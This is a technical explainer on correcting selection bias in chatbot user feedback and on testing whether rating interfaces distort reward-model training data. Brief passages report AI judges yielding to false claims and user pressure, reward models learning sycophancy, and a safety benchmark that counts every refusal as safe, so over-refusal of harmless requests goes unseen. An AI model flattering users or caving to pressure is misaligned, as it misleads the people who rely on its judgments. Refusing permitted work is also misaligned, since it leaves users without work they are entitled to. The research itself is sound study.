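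The developer also has to decide whether to sample responses or users. If the software chooses responses at random, someone who receives 50 responses a day is 50 times as likely to see a prompt as someone who receives one. That is appropriate for estimating the quality of the average response. To estimate the average user's satisfaction, the software should choose users at random and then choose one of the responses each user received.

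Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" An earlier version of its documentation lists the possible answers as 1, 2, 3 and "dismiss". Anthropic records dismissals, which distinguishes people who saw the question and declined to answer from people who never saw it. But according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, users can set the probability that the survey appears or turn it off, so those who find it annoying can remove themselves from the sample. *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a blog post that describes the survey as appearing "mid-flow", explains how.

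The rating doesn't include any of the conversation. Anthropic asks in a second question whether it may look at the transcript, and says it can't use the survey responses or these transcripts for training. These limits protect privacy and remove one way the survey could bias a model. But a low rating alone doesn't show what went wrong, and the transcripts that could explain it come only from people willing to share their code.

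The third option is to ask after a particular event. Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating* describes a prompt for customer-service and similar chatbots that appears after the second AI message, after 30 minutes of inactivity or when the user closes the chat. Each trigger reaches different people. Suppose 500 tenants leave after one draft, 90% of them satisfied, and another 500 ask for changes, 60% of them satisfied. Overall satisfaction is 75%, but a prompt after the second message would reach only the second group, so measured satisfaction would be 60%. If most of those who left early had instead given up in frustration, the same prompt would overstate satisfaction.

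Asking for a rating at the end of a conversation keeps users from judging an unfinished task, but Meta's heart reactions show how easily a pleasant goodbye can influence the rating. Asking "Did you get what you needed?" should help because the question is about the task, not the last message. Many users also leave without closing the conversation, so the developer should record how each conversation ended.

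| Way of asking | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always-visible icon | Finding serious failures | People with strong reactions respond most |
| Random prompt | Estimating overall satisfaction | Interrupts people, and many ignore it |
| Prompt after an event | Learning about a particular stage or outcome | Misses everyone who never reaches the event |

Users can't answer some questions right away. The tenant can judge the tone of her email immediately, but she won't know for days whether it persuaded the landlord to repair the boiler. In May 2023, ChatGPT users couldn't change a rating after submitting it, so someone in her position couldn't have corrected an early thumbs-up. Letting people revise a rating is an easy improvement, provided the log keeps both versions with their times.

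The app's developer could also ask users for a rating the next time they open the app, but that reaches only people who come back. In Google's coding chat, users whose messages had been more positive were slightly more likely to return the following month. Measuring long-term satisfaction only among returning users would therefore tend to overstate it. The developer could also email a random sample of users who have agreed to be contacted a week after they use the app, which could reach some of those who left.

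### What users know that annotators don't

Despite these problems, users can judge things that paid annotators can't. One developer in the Google study thanked the assistant for a suggestion that fixed a build error. An annotator reading the same code without access to the project could only guess whether it would work. The tenant likewise knows what her landlord is like and whether the boiler was repaired.

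Users also bring tasks that the developer didn't anticipate. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what ordinary people care about. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues for using users' written feedback rather than relying on AI models alone. It compares responses that a model revised using a user's feedback with responses it revised using only the conversation.

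Reaching more people doesn't make the sample representative. More than three-quarters of the respondents in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey were under 35, and 63% were men. Cooper and Zafiroglu don't claim that their sample represents ChatGPT users, but they found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. A company that relied on these ratings alone would hear most from frequent users and very little from people who tried its chatbot once and left.

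Thumbs-down ratings are most useful as a list of responses to investigate. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a reviewer with permission to read the conversation can often find out what. The clicks are unrepresentative, but that matters little here as long as nobody treats their number as a failure rate. To measure satisfaction, the developer should instead ask for ratings at random.

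Training on the ratings requires more caution, because the model will adapt to whatever gets a click. It makes sense to give the ratings a small weight at first, keep separate scores for accuracy and safety, and test all the planned changes together. Before launch, the developer should also count behaviours that people rarely complain about, such as unnecessary goodbyes and excessive praise, and check whether the model still refuses when it should.

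## Correcting for who gives feedback

In the earlier tenant example, 80% of people liked the draft, but only 44% of the logged clicks were thumbs-up, because 5% of dissatisfied users clicked and only 1% of satisfied users did. At these rates, 10,000 responses would produce 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. An analyst can recover the true 80% in several ways, but each requires information that the clicks don't contain.

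### Weighting the clicks

Inverse propensity weighting weights each recorded judgment by one divided by its feedback propensity. Satisfied users have a 1% chance of clicking and dissatisfied users have a 5% chance, so each thumbs-up stands for 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down for 20 dissatisfied ones. The 80 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 satisfied users and the 100 thumbs-down represent 2,000 dissatisfied ones, which gives the correct approval rate of 80%. If the analyst knows both click rates, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 84%.

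If the analyst has the click rates wrong, the same 180 clicks give a different answer.

| Assumed click rate of satisfied users | Assumed click rate of dissatisfied users | Corrected approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 1.3% | 2.6% | 62% |
| 1% | 5% | 80% |
| 0.9% | 9% | 89% |

In every row, the weighted clicks add up to 10,000 responses, so all four rows fit the log equally well. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help the analyst choose between them, because the log contains only two numbers, the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and there are three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two click rates.

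The ratio between the click rates matters more than their level. If the analyst assumed 2% and 10%, the weighted clicks would represent only 4,000 satisfied and 1,000 dissatisfied users. Dividing 4,000 by the 10,000 responses gives 40%, but dividing it by the weighted total of 5,000 gives 80% again. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes both calculations for systems that recommend films, songs or products. Dividing by the weighted total introduces a small bias, but the estimate often varies less from sample to sample.

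### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians call data missing at random if, among cases that look alike in the log, whether people answer is unrelated to what they would have answered. The name is misleading, because response rates can still differ greatly between groups. Programmers may click five times as often as people writing letters, as long as satisfaction doesn't affect how often people in either group click. Data are missing not at random if answering is still related to the answer after accounting for everything in the log. The thumbs in the example are missing not at random, because dissatisfaction makes people click. An analyst generally can't tell from the log alone which case applies, because it doesn't contain the opinions of people who didn't click.

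Evidence that this happens in practice comes from Yahoo's online radio service, where listeners could rate songs as they played. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 of its users in 2006, and about 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Most said they "very often" rated songs they loved (94%) or hated (78%), but only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about. The researchers also asked each user to rate ten randomly chosen songs, and these ratings included far fewer four- and five-star scores than those users had given by choice.

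The researchers used the random ratings to estimate propensities, dividing how often each score appeared in the ordinary ratings by how common it was in the random sample. Songs that a user would give one or two stars had about a 1% chance of being rated, compared with 3% for three stars, 6% for four and 23% for five, partly because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked. Using these propensities cut the average error in predicting the random ratings from 1.21 stars to 0.71.

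The researchers' model did much worse when it learned the propensities from the ordinary ratings, even when it started from the good estimates. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two-star opinions. The Yahoo propensities also run in the opposite direction from those in the chatbot example, so a developer can't safely reuse propensities from another product. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a review of the field, still listed estimating propensities for selection bias as an open problem.

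### Asking at random and asking again

The most direct remedy is to ask randomly chosen users whether the response satisfied them. If they all answer, the average needs no correction. The developer can also use the survey to calculate the click rates missing from the log. Suppose 80% of those surveyed are satisfied. If thumbs-up appear on 0.8% of all responses, the click rate among satisfied users must be 0.8% divided by 80%, or 1%. If thumbs-down appear on 1% of all responses, the rate among dissatisfied users must be 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. The developer can apply these rates to later clicks until the interface or the mix of users changes.

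Schnabel and colleagues used this method on the Yahoo data. They set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate propensities, then trained a recommender, weighting each ordinary rating's error by one over its propensity. The mean squared error on the remaining random ratings was 0.99, compared with 1.89 without weights. In a second test, 290 online workers browsed and rated coats in a simulated shop. The researchers predicted who would rate which coat from recorded features, such as the worker's age and the coat's colour, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The gain may have been smaller because recorded features explain only part of why people rate things, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

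Many of the people a developer asks for feedback won't answer. An American election survey shows how misleading the answers from those who do can be. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, analysed a questionnaire mailed to 3,892 people after the 2020 presidential election. The first mailing got 1,312 answers, a later one got 495, and 2,085 people never answered. Official turnout was 66.4%, so the researchers could check each corrected estimate against it.

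| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Count only the people who answered | 86.2% |
| Adjust for age, education and other characteristics | 80.6% |
| Assume that people who never answered resemble those who answered late | 84.2% |
| Model the link between voting and answering | 66.5% |

Turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first mailing and 81.9% among those who answered later, but only 42.4% among those who never answered. Late respondents were therefore a poor substitute for non-respondents.

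The successful model assumes that having voted changes the odds of answering by the same factor in both rounds. Miao, Li and Sun (2021) developed the general method in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*. Voters answer more readily, so they make up a smaller share of the people who still haven't answered after the first mailing. The model uses the difference between the rounds, along with census data, to estimate how strongly voting and answering are linked. Its match with official turnout was probably partly luck, since the 95% interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1% and other versions of the model gave estimates between 61% and 73%.

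A chatbot developer could send one reminder and record who answers each request. The reminder should come soon after the first request, because the assumption may fail if people learn something new before it arrives. By the following week, for example, the tenant may know whether her email got the boiler repaired.

Another option is to try harder to get answers from a small random sample of the people who didn't respond. If 300 of 1,000 users answer, the developer can choose 70 of the other 700 at random and offer to pay them for answering. Each of their answers then counts for ten of the 700. If all 70 answer, the developer doesn't have to assume anything about why the others stayed silent, but does have to assume that the payment doesn't change what people say.

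### Adjusting by topic and user group

Post-stratification divides responses into groups, estimates satisfaction in each, and weights the groups by their share of all responses instead of their share of clicks. The method works if feedback is missing at random within each group. Suppose half of the 10,000 responses are about code and satisfy 70% of users, while the other half are letters and satisfy 90%. The true average is again 80%.

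| What determines the click rate | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down on code | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down on letters | Raw approval | Post-stratified approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: 5% for code, 1% for letters | 175 and 75 | 45 and 5 | 73% | 80% |
| Satisfaction: 1% if satisfied, 5% if not | 35 and 75 | 45 and 25 | 44% | 48% |

The correction is exact when topic determines the click rate, but it removes only 4 of the 36 points of error when satisfaction does. Adjusting the election survey for demographics also left most of the error.

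Grouping by user as well as topic can help, for example by separating daily users from occasional ones. But 180 clicks spread over 50 groups average fewer than four per group. Pollsters handle small groups with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates each group partly from data on the others. This normally requires knowing how many people belong to each combination of characteristics. *Bounding MrP* (2026) shows how to report the range of possible estimates if a pollster knows only the separate totals, such as the number of young people and the number of graduates but not the number of young graduates. That range doesn't account for people whose opinions affect whether they answer.

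TikTok uses a more detailed version of the same idea for surveys that appear between videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained one model to predict whether a user would submit a survey, then weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability when training another model to predict what users would say. The number of surveys the user had submitted before was among the most important inputs. In a live test, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 3.53%. However, the submission model used only features of the user and the video, so it assumes that answers are missing at random given those features. The accuracy tests included only people who had answered, so they can't show whether the model is right about people who never do.

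### Heckman selection models

A Heckman selection model, named after the economist James Heckman, who published it in 1979, estimates the link between answering and opinion. It has one equation for each:

tendency to answer = a + b × Z + u

satisfaction = c + v

Here u and v are unmeasured influences, such as the user's mood. If they are correlated, the people who answer have unusual opinions. Z is something that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Without a Z, the model can identify the correlation only from the assumed shape of the distributions, usually bell curves, and its estimates can be very fragile.

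A developer can create Z by randomising how prominent the rating request is. Li and colleagues describe similar work by the political scientist Michael Bailey, who uses randomised treatments that change how likely people are to respond. Suppose 5% of users shown a faint request respond, with an average rating of 3.0 stars, while 30% of those shown a prominent one respond, with an average of 3.4. Because users were assigned to the requests at random, the difference suggests that less eager respondents are happier. If u and v follow bell curves, extending this pattern to all users gives an average of about 3.9 stars.

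The estimate depends heavily on that last step. A straight line through the same two points would reach 4.5 stars at a 100% response rate. The assumed shape of the curve matters less as more people answer the prominent request. The estimate also requires that the prominent request not change people's opinions, but an intrusive pop-up could annoy them into giving a lower rating.

### Reporting a range

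Bounds give the range of answers consistent with the data and a stated set of assumptions. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether they are satisfied, and 210 of the 300 who answer say yes. Satisfaction would be 21% if all 700 users who didn't answer were dissatisfied, and 91% if they were all satisfied. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why people didn't answer, though sampling error widens them a little.

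Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. For the 180 thumbs in the opening example, they run from 0.8% to 99%. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were often very conservative.

Adding assumptions narrows the range. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with the data alone and reporting how each further assumption changes the result. For thumbs ratings, an analyst might assume that dissatisfied users are between one and ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The bounds then become 44% to 89%. Because the assumption is stated, a reader who thinks the ratio could be 20 can see what to dispute.

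Knowing why some answers are missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for HIV prevalence in Malawi by treating some missing results, such as those lost through careless data collection, as unrelated to infection. Similarly, if a random fault kept the request from loading for 200 of the 700 silent users, the developer can leave out those 200, and the survey's bounds narrow from 21–91% to about 26–89%.

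Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that exact predictions often rest on assumptions that researchers can't defend, and that bounds show the trade-off between strong assumptions and strong findings. A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If a company will launch a model only when at least 40% of users are satisfied, bounds of 44% to 89% show that the model meets that requirement.

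### A Bayesian estimate of average quality

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, combine post-stratification with assumptions about how people use thumbs buttons. Their software groups prompts by topic, then estimates satisfaction in each topic and averages the results according to how common the topics are. For a topic with n responses, it has two equations:

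expected clicks = n × (q × s + (1 − q) × d)

expected thumbs-up = n × q × s

Here q is the share of satisfied users, s is their click rate and d is the click rate of dissatisfied users. With three unknowns and two equations, many combinations fit equally well, as in the opening example.

The Cisco researchers add the missing information through priors, which are ranges of plausible values that the model starts from and then updates with data. One prior centres s on 7%, with most of its weight between about 4% and 11%. Another centres the ratio d/s on 2.5, with most of its weight between 1.4 and 4.6. The prior for q is weak. The model is hierarchical, meaning that it treats the topics as related and uses data from the others to help estimate a topic with few clicks.

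The researchers tested the method on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot responses. They counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. Then they simulated clicks, giving each topic its own click rates. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points as the researchers raised the maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied click rates.

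| Highest possible ratio | Raw approval | Post-stratification by topic | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The Bayesian estimate stayed within 4 to 13 points of the truth. According to the paper's abstract, the raw rate was off by 25 to 43 points in the same tests, but the detailed results include errors as small as 2.5 points. When satisfaction had no effect on clicking, the Bayesian method was the worst of the three because its priors assume such an effect. In 50 further simulations where the highest ratio was 10, its 95% interval always contained the truth but was typically 40 points wide.

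The success depends on the priors. With weak priors, the researchers' other Bayesian models missed by 22 to 33 points in the main test. The simulation also drew each topic's satisfied click rate from between 2% and 12%, so the average rate was 7%. The prior was centred on that number, which a real developer wouldn't know.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading the priors off a dashboard by assuming that about half of users are satisfied. In the opening example, thumbs-up on 0.8% of responses and thumbs-down on 1% would give a satisfied click rate of 1.6% and a ratio of 1.25. Putting those values back into the equations will always give 50% satisfaction, because the shortcut assumed it. They reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for the error, but the true ratio in this example is 5, far outside the range that is likely under such a prior. Getting the click rates from a random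 survey on the same interface would be much safer.

Checking how well a model fits the clicks won't reveal a bad prior either. One version, in which satisfaction had no effect on clicking within a topic, fitted the simulated clicks almost as well as the best model, but its estimate of satisfaction was off by 26 points. The tests were also easier than real use in some ways. Users clicked on about 17% of responses, far more than in the products described earlier, and the researchers dropped the 49% of responses that didn't fit any topic.

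### Training on copies without true negatives

Some signals record only approval. If the tenant copies an email, she probably liked it, but if she doesn't, she may have disliked it or just read it and moved on. Meta's heart model treated every unmarked message as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that estimates how likely the user is to have liked each unmarked response.

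The method assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are inclined to act. This puts every response in one of four groups.

| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | Copied | Not copied |
| Dislikes the response | Not copied | Not copied |

Two small neural networks estimate the probability that the user likes the response (y) and the probability that she is inclined to act (t). If she didn't copy it, the probability that she liked it anyway is

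w = y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

Suppose users like 80% of answers and never copy one they dislike. In casual chat, where people rarely copy anything, they might copy 10% of the answers they like, so there is still a 78% chance that they liked an answer they didn't copy. For factual questions, they might copy 90% of the answers they like, and that chance falls to 29%. The lack of a copy is therefore much stronger evidence of dislike when people usually copy good answers.

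The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of on definite labels. Its loss for each response is

−(w × log y + (1 − w) × log(1 − y))

with w equal to 1 for copied responses. The software calculates w from the current networks, holds it fixed while it updates them, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. The difficulty is getting them right, because the log reveals only the product of y and t. A copy rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like the response and 10% of those copy it, or the reverse. The two networks also have interchangeable roles in the formulas, so the training objective alone can't determine which of them represents preference.

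The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels, which they hid to simulate copying. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Unmarked responses treated as negative | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

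Most of the gain came from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also achieve. The advantage over the crudest method was largest when few good responses were copied. On UltraFeedback, it shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of good responses that were copied rose from 10% to 90%.

These simulations don't fully test the idea behind the method. The proof assumes that the inclination to act is unrelated to preference once the prompt and response are known, but in the simulation it depended on preference. The inclination apparently didn't depend on the type of request, so the tests didn't reproduce the contrast between factual questions and casual chat. The networks also took their inputs from an existing reward model, which may have helped them recognise good responses.

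Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots for safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.93 with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing method and 0.84 when silence counted as dislike. An AI judge counted every refusal as safe, so these scores can't show whether the chatbot also began refusing harmless requests.

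### Averages and reward models need different corrections

A selection effect can ruin an average while leaving a ranking intact. Let k be the click rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. Then

log-odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = log-odds of satisfaction − log k

In the opening example, k is 5, so the log-odds fall by 1.6, which reduces 80% approval to 44%. If k is 5 for every response, a reward model trained on the thumbs will score them all 1.6 too low but still rank them correctly. Suppose instead that k is 10 for blunt answers and 2 for evasive ones, and that each kind satisfies 80% of users. Blunt answers would get 29% thumbs-up and evasive ones 67%, so the reward model would learn to score evasive answers higher.

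A developer needs the overall click rates to estimate average quality, but training a reward model requires knowing how those rates differ between kinds of response.

| Correction | For average quality | For reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey with follow-up | Best choice | Gives unbiased examples, though few, and click rates for weighting the rest |
| Post-stratification | Good when topic or user group explains who answers | Balances topics but leaves the labels within each topic biased |
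| Heckman model | Useful with a randomised request | Hard to apply to individual responses |
| Bounds | Shows how far the answer depends on assumptions | Can show whether a preference would survive different click rates |
| Hierarchical Bayesian estimate | Useful if the click rates come from a survey | Not designed for it |
| ImplicitRM | Not designed for it | Promising, but untested on real clicks |

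Inverse propensity weighting works for both purposes, but very small propensities cause more trouble in training. A judgment with a propensity of 0.1% counts as much as 1,000 judgments that were certain to be given, so a single misclick can distort what the model learns. Schnabel and colleagues show that overestimating the smallest propensities can be worthwhile, because it makes the results more stable while adding some bias. A developer can do this by capping the weights, and should check whether the reward model's rankings change with the cap.

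These methods all reweight judgments or fill in missing ones, so none can correct a judgment that the display has altered. On compar:IA, cached answers lost 78% of decisive votes to fresh ones because they appeared almost instantly. If the visitors who didn't vote had voted and reacted the same way, the cached answers would still have lost.

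## Testing whether the interface shaped the data

Before redesigning a display, a developer has to find out whether it altered people's judgments. The usual checks are poor at detecting this because they compare votes that all came from the same interface.

### Why biased data can pass the usual checks

Suppose again that a small screen cuts off the tenant's formal email, and the share of people choosing it falls from 73% to 60%. A team trains a reward model on most of these votes and tests it on the rest. The test votes came from the same screen, so a model that predicts 60% looks accurate.

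Checking whether the result is stable can't show whether the interface shaped it either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, people compared the same pairs with and without a label. The researchers repeatedly split the votes into random halves and checked whether both halves gave the same preferences. The reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, where 1 is perfect. Both versions gave highly repeatable results, but only a comparison between them can show whether the label changed people's preferences.

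*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains the statistics behind this. The paper offers a hypothesis about stress among annotators, without data, but its argument applies equally to interfaces. Random errors average out as votes accumulate, but a bias in one direction remains, even when annotators work independently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar result for reward models. A model fitted to votes that favour agreeing with the user will favour agreement too, even with unlimited data.

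### Choice blindness

Asking annotators to explain their votes seems like a stronger check. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if they were asked to explain a choice they hadn't made. Fifty online workers each picked the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen response on its own and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

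People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% interval of 86% to 94%. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps when they happened.

Some participants defended the response they had rejected. One had chosen an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly fitted the rejected response. Another 69 fitted the response the person had chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either.

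The 69 suggest that many people remembered their choice and either overlooked the swap or didn't bother to report it. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. AI models first sorted the explanations, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall detection rate.

The experiment shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a considered vote. It also suggests that annotators can't be relied on to report a software fault that attaches their vote to the wrong response. It doesn't show that 91% of votes are unreliable, because the swap happened after people had voted and didn't change any recorded preference.

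Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, by telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some of these nine seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply gave a choice without reasons. Open pressure had a much larger effect than the false claim, with the typical model changing its answer about 91% of the time when the user said that the other response was much better.

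### Training on flipped labels

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model's training data can contain before anyone would notice. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF and kept the original labels on the 8,552 test pairs.

| Training labels flipped | Fall in test accuracy, in points | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
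| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

A fall of 0.9 points is unlikely to alarm anyone, but the reward margin, which is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, shrank much faster. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin in DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion, it took 33%. Commercial reward models are usually larger and may tolerate more flipped labels.

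A smaller margin doesn't always change the ranking. If 73% of people prefer the formal email and 10% of the labels flip at random, the recorded share falls to 68% and the fitted gap from about 1 to 0.77, but the formal email still ranks first. In the experiment, however, the reward model trained with 10% of labels flipped preferred a different response from the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely moved because new correct answers offset most of the new errors. Comparing two models' choices can therefore reveal changes that don't show up in their accuracy.

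The growing correlation with length fits what Singhal and colleagues found. Wu's paper describes the correlation as rising from 0.16 to 0.39, but 0.16 is an ordinary correlation, while 0.39 is a rank correlation with 50% of labels flipped. The ordinary correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, but was only 0.15 at 50%.

Errors did far more harm when they fell on close pairs. Wu flipped all the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly wiped out the signal in both models. DeBERTa's choices then differed from those of its clean version on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% produced by flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the widest margins produced differences on 23%. Habits and layout probably also have the most influence on close pairs. But a real interface would rarely reverse every close vote, so the experiment is an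 extreme case.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu judged the picks with the clean reward model, so the test measured agreement with that model and not with people. The picks of the model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model, including that one, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a team shouldn't judge a reward model by those scores.

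### Random errors and one-sided errors

Random errors also did little harm to reward models in other experiments. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to its score without the errors. This suggests that careless clicks do little harm, but errors caused by an interface can do more damage even when there are fewer of them.

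Suppose 52 of 100 tenants prefer the formal email and 48 prefer the chatty one. If 10% of votes flip at random, the expected result is 51.6 to 48.4, and with enough votes the formal email still wins. If instead the interface cuts off the formal email, and five of the people who would have preferred it choose the chatty one, the formal email loses 47 to 53. Only half as many labels are wrong, but they all favour the chatty email, so collecting more votes makes the team more confident in the wrong winner.

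Random flips are therefore useful for testing how sensitive a check is. If a check fails to detect random flips in 10% of labels, it can't be trusted to find a subtler problem. But the experiments can't show how much interface bias is safe, because the harm depends on which responses the errors favour. Wu's test labels were also free of the added errors. A developer's test labels usually come from the same interface as the training labels, so the bias may not lower measured accuracy at all.

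### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Another common response to unreliable votes is to remove unreliable annotators. The abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the paper's details support a smaller figure.

The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random groups of prompts, and split people at the median ratio. Then they repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half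 changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to add the two together, although no team would apply both filters. The comparison also had no randomly chosen half, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

The ratio also probably doesn't measure noise, because it doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Li and colleagues wrote prompts to span different levels of harm, so ratings within a theme ought to vary. Someone who separates mild privacy questions from dangerous ones may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all about the same.

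The filter also makes the standard stricter, because the more consistent half of annotators that it keeps rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this gap as a bias among inconsistent annotators, but without a correct answer for each prompt, it could equally reflect different values. They also found that personal characteristics barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove one demographic group. Li and colleagues found that such characteristics did predict the ratings themselves, but together explained only about 2% of the variation. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

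Removing people who disagree also improves the statistics that teams use to judge quality. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, warns that a high agreement score can simply mean the team dropped dissenting annotators or labels.

Repeating the same question is a better test of consistency, but it can favor annotators who choose by position. If the repeat shows both emails in their original positions, an annotator who always clicks the top one will be perfectly consistent, while a careful annotator who wavers between two good emails won't be. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then keep the position bias and discard the careful judgment, so some repeats should reverse the order.

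Individual scores are also very noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports an overall match rate of 68% in its repeat test. Someone whose true rate is 68% will usually match on 10 to 17 of 20 repeats, so a cutoff at 60% would remove many ordinary annotators. It seems better to exclude only people who are clearly clicking at random, give the rest equal weight, and report whether the result changes under a stricter filter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering or weighting improves reward models.

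### Running an experiment on the interface

Wu found that statistical tests comparing a suspect reward model with a clean one could reliably detect when 20% of the labels had been flipped. Developers don't have a clean model, but they can collect votes through a second interface and look for differences. The comparison is fair if they assign users to interfaces at random, much as compar:IA randomly chose between fresh and stored answers.

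The two interfaces should differ in only one element, such as the height of the text panel. If the panel height and the question both change, the developer won't know which change affected the votes. The software can randomise the order of two answers separately for every comparison, but for most other elements it should assign each person to one version for the whole test. Someone who sees the panel change size between questions may wonder what the test is about.

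Both groups should judge the same pairs of responses where possible, so that differences between the pairs don't obscure the interface's effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their smaller experiments on question wording and training. When they excluded someone for inattention or poor comprehension, they gave that person's exact set of pairs to a replacement. This keeps the pairs matched, but it can introduce a selection effect if one interface is more tiring or confusing and so more of its users are excluded. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to either group, and a second analysis should apply the exclusions.

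The team should also write down the main outcome before looking at any votes. For a test of panel height, that outcome could be the share of votes won by the longer answer. If the team instead checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the interface has no effect.

People who don't vote belong in the results too. Suppose the software shows each version to 1,000 people.

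| | Short panel | Tall panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the longer answer | 180 | 270 |
| Chose the shorter answer | 120 | 230 |
| Didn't vote | 700 | 500 |
| Longer answer's share of votes | 60% | 54% |

The tall panel may have weakened the preference for length, or it may have changed nobody's judgment and attracted 200 extra voters who split 90 to 110. Either explanation would produce the same result and change the training data, but they call for different remedies. To tell them apart, the developer can repeat the test with paid annotators who must answer every question, or calculate bounds as Chen and colleagues did for votes on cached answers. "Can't tell" answers need the same treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left them out, so if one wording led more people to give that answer, the remaining votes would come from a different mix of people and pairs.

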